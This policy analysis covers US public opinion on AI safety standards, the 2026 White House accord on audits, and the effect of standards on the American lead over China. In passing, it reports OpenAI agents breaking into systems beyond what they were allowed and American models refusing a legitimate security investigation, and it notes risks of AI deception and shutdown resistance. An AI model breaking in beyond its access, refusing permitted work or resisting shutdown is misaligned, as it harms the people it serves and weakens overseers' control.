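Two libertarian organizations drew different conclusions from the exit polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that a majority had called data centers a top issue. The Cato Institute concluded that AI was on many voters' minds but didn't define the election for many of them. Cato's conclusion fits the evidence better because AI ranked last in several of the NBC exit polls, behind concerns such as the cost of living and corruption. Cato also noted that voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to back Democrats. But Democratic voters already cared more about AI, so this pattern could have appeared even if no one changed sides.

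CBS News found that roughly six in ten voters called Trump a factor in their House vote, and that opposition to him overwhelmingly motivated people backing Democrats. This is hard to reconcile with investment analyst Aidan Yao's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

The election may affect standards more by changing who runs Congress than through what voters meant by it. Senator Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Commerce Committee that Cruz now leads, has proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026). Such a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. It would therefore need support from Republican senators, whose voters mostly favor safety rules but rank AI twelfth among the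 issues that decide their vote. Those senators could probably support or block the bill without losing many voters.

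## Who should write, impose and check the standards

A federal law on AI safety would have to specify who writes the standards, who enforces them and who checks whether a model meets them. The agreement that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on auditors the companies hire. Polls with separate questions on each job give a better idea of whether people want this arrangement.

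### Required or voluntary

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about several of these choices on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents picked one of two approaches or said they were not sure.

| Approach that won | Alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 |
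| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65–22 | 70–19 | 62–24 |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62–24 | 67–23 | 61–25 |

The institute used opt-in panels and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, which is small next to these gaps. The wording is a bigger concern because the institute campaigns for caution. It says it paired options with their strongest objections, but the question behind the 78–8 result, as published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), includes no objection to mandatory standards. Respondents read that the standards would guard against bioweapons and loss of human control, but nothing about cost or delay.

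Other questions in the survey did mention red tape, slower innovation or too much government influence. Among these, the questions about testing and review drew 59% to 71% support. That range, still a clear majority, is a better guide than 78% to how much support would remain in the face of political opposition.

While 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation, only 21% chose it over standards, so at least 42% would drop it once standards were available. The first result is therefore weak evidence of how many people want a ban.

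The question about government review is probably the fairest of the five, because its options differ mainly in whether a company may refuse. Trump's order, signed eight days before the survey began, asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the White House called off a signing in May because Trump worried about the US lead over China. The final text rules out using the order to create a mandatory licensing system. Most Republicans in the survey preferred required review, though the question did not mention that voluntary review was Trump's policy. Support was lower among voters under 35, 50% of whom chose required review.

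### A ban on data centers against a regulated option

The institute also asked voters about data centers in their own community. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to keep new ones out and 21% preferred to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with "AI guardrails", 38% preferred to keep them out and 47% preferred to allow them. The description of the ban was the same in both questions, so at least 19% of voters would block new data centers if there were no AI-specific rules, but would not choose to block them if there were guardrails.

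The question's wording doesn't quite support the institute's conclusion that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules. The guardrails in this question could include job protections such as retraining, so some people may have switched because they were worried about work, not dangerous models. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but the only other choice they had was a data center without them. When respondents could refuse the data center altogether, Democrats split 44–44, and Republicans accepted it by 54% to 29%.

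November's local votes on data centers cannot show how many opponents would accept the centers in exchange for safety standards. If the survey is roughly right, politicians who want to build data centers have a reason to support such standards, particularly in Republican areas.

### Writing the rules and checking them

In the institute's question on who should lead, "company-led" meant that companies would write their own standards and judge whether they had met them. "Government-led" meant that the federal government would do both. The question had no option for voters who wanted companies to help write the rules and outsiders to check them.

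Gallup's 2025 survey asked separately who should write the rules and who should do the testing. Vigers and Lall reported that 54% thought the government should create the rules, 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set, and 16% would let each company create its own. Independent experts were the most popular choice for testing, at 72%. Americans seem fairly relaxed about the industry helping to write common rules, as long as no company writes its own. Company-led standards did much worse in the AI Policy Institute's poll, losing 62–24, most likely because that version let companies grade themselves.

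In the institute's survey, fewer people supported testing by government experts (59%) than a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release (71%). The gap was larger among Democrats (56% versus 72%) than among Republicans (65% versus 72%). The question about government experts described an existing arrangement with companies, not a new legal duty, so who does the testing may not explain the whole gap.

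The survey company Verasight found even larger majorities when it questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. In its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a system found to pose a risk. The questions mentioned no drawbacks to either proposal, and respondents apparently could not say that they were unsure, since support and opposition add up to about 100% on each.

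Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Only 49% said the government, 16% said the company, and 35% were not sure. Those who picked a side still favored the government by three to one, but the public was much less certain than it was about the proposal to block risky systems. In that proposal, somebody had already found the risk, whereas in a real dispute the two sides argue about whether there is one.

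Republican voters are a harder test of support for mandatory rules, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 of them from 8 to 10 May. The sponsor is an advocacy group that had urged the White House that same week to adopt mandatory testing of frontier models, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*.

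Several of its questions favor the answer it wanted. One asked whether "Big Tech companies" should be allowed to police themselves, and 82% agreed that they should not. Another set Sacks's remark that "we've got to let the private sector cook" against a promise by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to keep things safe, and respondents preferred Bessent's statement by 71% to 12%. A third offered a choice between a safety review like the one for new medicines and government approval before release. Both are forms of prior approval, so the small share who chose "neither" is a poor measure of how many Republicans oppose prior approval.

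The most useful question had three options and named no politician. Independent security testing required by law got 71%, voluntary testing by the companies got 17%, and no testing standards got 12%. Even here, the first option combined a legal duty with an outside tester, so respondents couldn't choose one without the other. Americans for Responsible Innovation also found 85% support for compulsory third-party audits, which at least suggests that Republicans don't object to the outside tester.

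Both the federal government and the states could write such laws. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reported that 52% of 1,330 adults wanted the federal government, not the states, to take the lead. Of all respondents, 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among Republicans, 53% thought it had done too little. The interviews ended in March, before Anthropic previewed Mythos, so the model's hacking skill cannot explain the result.

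Most of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would let states regulate AI, even if they want Washington to lead. Half would allow it until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules with no such limit. Trump has spent a year trying to bar states from regulating AI, but only 16% of respondents, and only 20% of Republicans, would do so.

### Opinion after hearing the case against

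In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels to see whether hearing objections to government tests would change their minds about them. The proposal was to test any AI program that would make important decisions about people, for example on loans, hiring or medical coverage, and to keep it out of general use if it failed. Respondents read and rated five arguments in favor and five against before giving a verdict. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material.

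Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 77% to 84% of respondents found each argument in favor convincing, and 59% to 69% found each argument against convincing. At the end, 79% favored the tests, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. Many respondents evidently saw merit in the objections but still wanted the tests. Steven Kull, who directs the program, described the public as wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI, according to the University of Maryland (2025).

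None of the five objections in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) mentioned China, which is odd because the report itself notes that the White House opposed regulation as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. The closest objection was that caution would hurt innovation and deprive the country of some of AI's benefits, which 60% found convincing. Another 'objection, that the private sector can deal with risks faster than the government, was found convincing by 64%.

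Respondents did consider an argument about rivals later in the survey, when asked about a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision. Sixty percent were convinced by the argument that countries or terrorists outside the treaty would gain an advantage, but 74% still supported the treaty. The same argument included claims that such weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so the 60% doesn't measure worry about rivals alone. The 2024 New Majority survey remains better evidence of China's effect on support for domestic rules.

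The Maryland tests also differ from those in most proposals for frontier AI, because they would look for bias, weak privacy protection and breaches of regulations, not for whether a model could help someone make bioweapons. Respondents read that either the government or a third party it had verified would run the tests, so the 79% does not show that people want officials to do the testing.

### What the companies agreed to in September

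Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control in the White House accord. Each company should monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, including helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and for unintended break-ins like those by OpenAI's agents. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord.

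Each company chooses its own auditor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on qualifications for auditors, a test of independence, a common testing method or a duty to publish the results. The auditor's job is also narrower than "safety audit" suggests, because the auditor assesses only whether the company's own controls work as intended. An honest auditor could pass a company whose controls work as intended but are designed to catch too little.

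On 3 December the administration and the companies added dates. By the end of December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will thus be hired up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit are due, and they have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on board committees is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

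Here is how the accord compares with what survey respondents wanted. The figure on writing the rules comes from Gallup, the figure on making them compulsory comes from the AI Policy Institute, and the other three come from Verasight.

| Question | What respondents wanted | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies comply? | Required review over voluntary, 65–22 | No |
| Who writes the standards? | Government 54%, companies jointly 53%, each company alone 16% | Each company sets internal standards, and the companies meet to develop shared ones |
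| Who checks? | Independent reviewers before deployment, 89% | An internal team and an auditor the company picks |
| Does the public see the results? | Disclosure of safety tests, 89% | No duty to publish |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, if it finds a risk, 80% | No new power |

The accord comes closest to public opinion on outside checking, a real change for this administration. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The accord is furthest from public opinion on enforcement, because it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word and puts no agency in charge. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each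 other". He also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already supply regulation, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort, AP reported. The FBI can investigate crimes committed with a model, but that does not give it a role in deciding whether the model is ready for release.

Supporters have a better answer on enforcement. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks them. That might work against a company that hired no auditor, but it would be much harder against one that hired a lenient auditor, since the companies never promised a strict one. The Cato Institute counts the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage, because a government licensing system could become slow and rigid while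 the technology changes. A license that tested knowledge of outdated models would be of little use.

The accord could also become the basis for a law. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Congress could keep the four layers while adding rules on who may audit and what happens after a failure. Most of the public would probably like such a law better than the present version, judging by the preference for required review.

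### Distrust of companies and of government

Most Americans have not trusted the industry to regulate itself for some time. In August 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters in a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, around three quarters distrusted AI leaders. Many are also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. When Verasight asked about rules the industry had proposed for itself, 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies and 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Anthropic's detailed plan for outside testing presumably faces the same doubt.

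Many people distrust both AI companies and the government, so distrust of companies is not a simple argument for government control. In a February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). At least 26% must therefore lack confidence in both. The minimum overlap is larger in the Maryland survey. There, 84% found convincing the argument that companies recklessly cut corners on safety testing, and 69% found convincing the objection that the tests would give federal bureaucrats too much power, which was the most persuasive of the five objections. At least 53% must have found both convincing.

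These people have an obvious reason to prefer an outside body, and Gallup's respondents chose independent experts over government testers by a wide margin. Distrust may not be the only reason, since "independent experts" is a flattering description and some respondents may have assumed that experts would know more than officials. Gallup could check whether people who distrust both institutions choose independent experts more often than everyone else does.

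*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a national survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted government more were more likely to favor regulating AI, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. If that still holds, a law that leaves the standards entirely to a federal agency could lose the support of voters who distrust both the companies and the federal government.

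Which party's voters trust the government less to regulate AI depends on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI has risen from 54% to 74% since 2024, while the share of Republicans has fallen from 70% to 61%. That may be why Democrats were less enthusiastic than Republicans about government experts testing models. Democrats still preferred government-led standards to letting companies judge themselves.

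So "independent" can mean independent of different people. A Democrat may want testers whom Trump's appointees cannot pressure. Eastland reported that administration officials have worried that many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI down. An auditor who takes no company money could still look partisan to one side or the other.

Congress could deal with part of this problem by writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced models, into law. The center exists only by executive action, so any president could close it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 64% supported authorizing it through legislation and 17% were opposed. Support was almost identical among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (66%). A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but its leaders would still answer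 to the president unless Congress also protected them.

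## Whether safety standards would cost the United States its lead

Voters asked to weigh safety standards against the US lead over China aren't told how much of that lead the standards might take away. The answer depends on how much time the standards would take and how much of that time China could use to catch up. Few voters could estimate either, but the evidence allows some rough estimates.

### How far ahead the United States is

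American companies had the best AI models in late 2026, although three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. On average, the best Chinese models have performed about as well as the best American models did seven months earlier, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

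Other measurements in months are similar. In spring 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for Chinese models that anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On cybersecurity alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind.

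The gap can look much smaller as a percentage. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models only 3% behind on a test called LiveBench, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had already called the gap "effectively closed" at 2.7% in March, two months before the 9% figure. These percentages depend heavily on the test. When the best models get most questions right, a large difference in ability may add only a point or two to the score.

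Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In August the best Chinese models scored 60, only three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so part of the wider gap comes from the new questions. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

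Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month American lead may be too low, because it counts from the day a company releases a model. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that is the author's personal estimate.

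### Where the gap comes from

The biggest American advantage is in chips. According to ChinaTalk, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so by that estimate each doubling is worth roughly three and a quarter months.

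The real lead is about half that, largely because Chinese companies use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger American ones. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about six and a half months, although ChinaTalk calls the evidence for that figure scarce.

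Copying explains only part of China's progress. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have published innovations that American researchers recognize. China also produces plenty of AI talent, but much of it works in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese companies also earn less than their American rivals. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

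A testing requirement wouldn't take away an American company's chips, researchers or customers. It could still use up staff time and delay a release.

### What the state laws require and what they cost

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, the laws mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, tell the government about serious dangers, and refrain from punishing employees who report violations. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires official approval before a company releases a model.

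Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to an independent standard. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten estimates that such demands would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. It starts from the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that test models, which it puts at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, and allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. That is about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it assumes for training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI labs told Astral Codex Ten that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1%, and it allows perhaps another 1% for future demands such as outside audits. These are informal guesses from 2025, before any of the three laws took effect.

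If a doubling of computing power is worth three and a quarter months, a company that spends 2% of its computing budget on safety loses about three days of its lead. Spending 10% would shorten the lead by only about two weeks, and 20% by about a month. The calculation is weak because Astral Codex Ten converted delay into money along with everything else, and a two-month test holds up a release for two months however little it costs.

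### How long the delays have been so far

No state law has been in force long enough to show how a mandatory audit affects release schedules. Recent pauses and government reviews give some idea of how long a delay might be.

| Delay in 2026 | What stopped | Length | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Two weeks | 7% |
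| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Public access, under a federal export-control order | At most 22 days | 10% |
| Voluntary government review | Public release | Up to 30 days | 14% |

Both of OpenAI's pauses were voluntary. Axios reported the August pause, and OpenAI described the second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and the order kept it from users until 1 July (Cain, *China has subverted the AI race*, 2026).

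The order suspending Fable 5 delayed the model's use but not its development, because Anthropic had already built it. The case resembles the delay that Sacks warned about because of when two Chinese models came out. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared while officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's models, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 15 days after Fable 5 returned. But Moonshot must have been working on Kimi K3 well before June, so the suspension can't explain how good it was.

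Skipping safety work can also slow a company down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) notes that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks to lose no time overall. This is plausible, but nobody can know how fast OpenAI would have moved under stricter rules, and some careful companies would have avoided the accidents even without such rules.

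Safeguards can also drive away customers without slowing research. Cain reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the best American models refused to help because the work resembled hacking, so the company downloaded and used GLM-5.2 instead. A voter who wants American AI to be the most widely used might count this as losing ground, even though the American models were better.

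### Holding back a release or slowing the research

ChinaTalk distinguishes two policies that polls often group together as slower development. A government could limit research inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research, or it could make companies test finished models for longer before release. Most independent standards would require longer testing.

If American companies held every new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for the models they distill, while American research continued inside the labs. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. That corresponds to a *k* close to 1 in the earlier formula, *L* − (1 − *k*)*d*, where *k* is the share of an American delay that passes on to China.

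If American companies held models back for longer than their lead over Chinese companies, the best model on the market might for a time be Chinese. The United States would still have better systems in its labs, but this would be a problem for politicians because voters couldn't use those systems and might reasonably doubt that they existed.

Limits on research would reduce the American lead more, because China's own research would continue. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful figure is the gap that would remain if America slowed down, which depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a chunk of the lead but not all of it. For example, halving the computing power of American labs would set them back about three and a quarter months if the past relationship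 between computing power and ability holds.

### How rivalry lowers safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works without a disaster.

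Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a hypothetical race, an American team has a capability of 0.8 and a Chinese team has 0.6. Both teams know these numbers, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the American team chooses a safety level of 0.9, the Chinese team can win with any level below 0.7. Winning with a level just below 0.7 is worth almost 0.7 to the Chinese team, while an American victory is worth only 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. So the Chinese team cuts safety and takes the lead, and the American team has to cut its own safety in response.

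Both sides stop cutting safety when the Americans reach 0.4, meaning an American victory has a 40% chance of being safe. To beat them, the Chinese would have to go below 0.2, and they value a 20% chance of winning safely no more than a 40% chance of the Americans doing so. The Americans keep their lead, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

A team that is behind by *D* has to cut its safety to just under *s* − *D* to win. That is worthwhile if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently, if *s* is greater than *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the other team to do this.

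| American lead | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If enmity were 0.5 and a law fixed American safety at 0.9, the United States would lose the race with a lead of 0.2 but not with a lead of 0.5. Less enmity helps in the same way as a longer lead, so the model gives some support to both export controls and talks with Beijing.

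The model also shows why a national standard could help even if China ignored it. Suppose a second American company has a capability of 0.78, only 0.02 behind the leading company. Without a common rule, the leading company can't raise its safety level above 0.04 without risking being overtaken. If the law held both American companies to a safety level of 0.4, neither could undercut the other, and the Chinese team would still have no reason to try. In this example, the standard makes the American companies ten times as likely to avoid a disaster and doesn't cause the country to lose its lead.

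Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that having more teams, or better information about everyone's capabilities, can increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it in front.

Real countries don't race to a single finish line, and a safety rule may slow them repeatedly. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this slowing by making unsafe developers faster in every round, and it also imposes an extra cost on developers who act safely. A one-time delay of two months shortens a lead by only two months, but a permanent slowdown eventually uses up any lead. Suppose a careless rival starts seven months of work behind but works 20% faster. It catches up after 35 months, so the leader still wins if it needs only two more years to finish, but loses if it needs five.

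People seem to respond to rivalry roughly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. The risk from unsafe development built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early choices, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind helped explain unsafe choices, beyond the participants' own willingness to take risks. However, only the unsafe player bore the risk in this game, and the participants weren't running governments or companies.

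### What China requires and what its officials say

Chinese developers also have to follow rules. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Output must also uphold "core socialist values". The measures don't apply to systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they burden Chinese chatbot developers but do little to limit dangerous research.

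ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asked in July 2026 how Beijing would react once a Chinese company built a model with hacking skills like those of Mythos. Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang had predicted such a model by the end of the year. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, which shows that at least one Chinese company will sometimes delay a release for safety.

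Senior Chinese officials talk about controlling AI in terms that many American safety advocates would welcome. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". MIRI favors an international agreement and collected statements that make one look possible, so its list isn't a balanced sample.

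China also gives up little by making these statements. It is seven months behind, so it has an obvious reason to want the United States to slow down, and calling for a global framework doesn't commit it to inspections. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The party newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

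In a technical document from September 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, warned that AI was showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and might exceed human control. It also listed deception and resistance to shutdown as risks. This is a better reason to take the concern seriously than diplomats' statements are, because standards writers have less reason to impress foreigners. The document also weakens Astral Codex Ten's 2025 claim that the Chinese "don't really believe in" self-improving AI, which was one reason to think they wouldn't make sacrifices to prevent it.

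### Ways to lower the price

Export controls probably affect the lead far more than safety rules do. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Selling advanced chips to China openly could cut the ratio to about two. If total computing power eventually followed the same ratios, a drop from ten to two would shorten the lead by about seven and a half months, while safety rules that use 2% of the budget would shorten it by three days. Yet Sacks, who warns that safety regulation could lose the race, also opposed a Biden administration rule that controlled chip sales worldwide.

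China could produce good models even if the chip export controls were working. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the controls hold back the whole industry, which also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, more than they stop any one training run. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases since the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia. The policy may not last. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said Washington faced a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

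American companies can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses held, the lead might grow from about seven months to 13, but an American delay in releasing models would no longer slow China. Under current conditions, a three-month delay would leave a lead of five and a half months if *k* is one half. The same delay would leave ten months if there were no distillation and *k* were zero.

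Spies could still erase the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and Parrack warns that the companies are not on track to stop a determined government. Safety rules can help, as SB 53 does by making large developers report how they protect unreleased weights. But a law that required longer tests without better security would leave finished models exposed to theft for longer.

Safety standards would reduce the United States' lead least under an agreement with China, because both countries would accept the same delay. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that Beijing is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing makes the other side more likely to race as well, which would leave less room for cooperation. Both could be right if Beijing concludes from chip controls that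 it can't win, but hears talk of dominance and decides that stopping is too dangerous.

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States had to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Without a number, a politician can accept standards in principle and postpone them indefinitely.

### The case for a high price and the case for a low one

The best argument that safety standards would greatly weaken the American lead is that each month of it may soon matter much more than it does now. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If this process doubled the speed of research every three months and China was seven months behind, American researchers would be working about five times as fast as Chinese ones. A three-month American delay would cut that to two and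 a half times, even though the lead in months would have fallen by less than half. A regulator might also take much longer than three months, particularly if it could withhold approval indefinitely. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

The best argument that safety standards would do little to shrink the American lead is that the lead rests on chips, which the United States would still have during safety testing. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about three and a half times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast. On that estimate, it could work at a little over half speed and still keep up with China. Chinese companies would also have less to copy while American models were in testing. An advantage in chips should matter more as AI gets faster at doing research by itself,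 so self-improvement supports this argument as well as the case for hurrying.

The low estimate is much more convincing for audits and incident reports like those in the state laws. Even if Astral Codex Ten's 1 to 2% were ten times too low, the United States would lose between two weeks and a month of its lead. A one- or two-month test before release could take up more of the lead, but the country would still be ahead on any of the estimates in months above, as long as the test had a deadline. An open-ended slowdown in research could erase the whole lead, especially if Washington sold China the chips or companies failed to protect their models.

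## Voters in other countries

The United States makes the best AI, which gives it a lead that Britain, Germany and Canada lack. If support for caution depends on having that lead, it should be weaker in those three countries. If the American polls mostly reflect fear from the summer of 2026, support should be weaker in earlier surveys. Researchers have less data from outside the United States and Britain. GovAI's review of public attitudes draws mainly on North America and Europe, and it cautions against applying the findings elsewhere.

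### An experiment in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg gave the same survey to 14,239 adults from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. This let them estimate how much each feature matters to people without asking directly.

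Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each respondent chose one proposal from each of nine pairs. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare.

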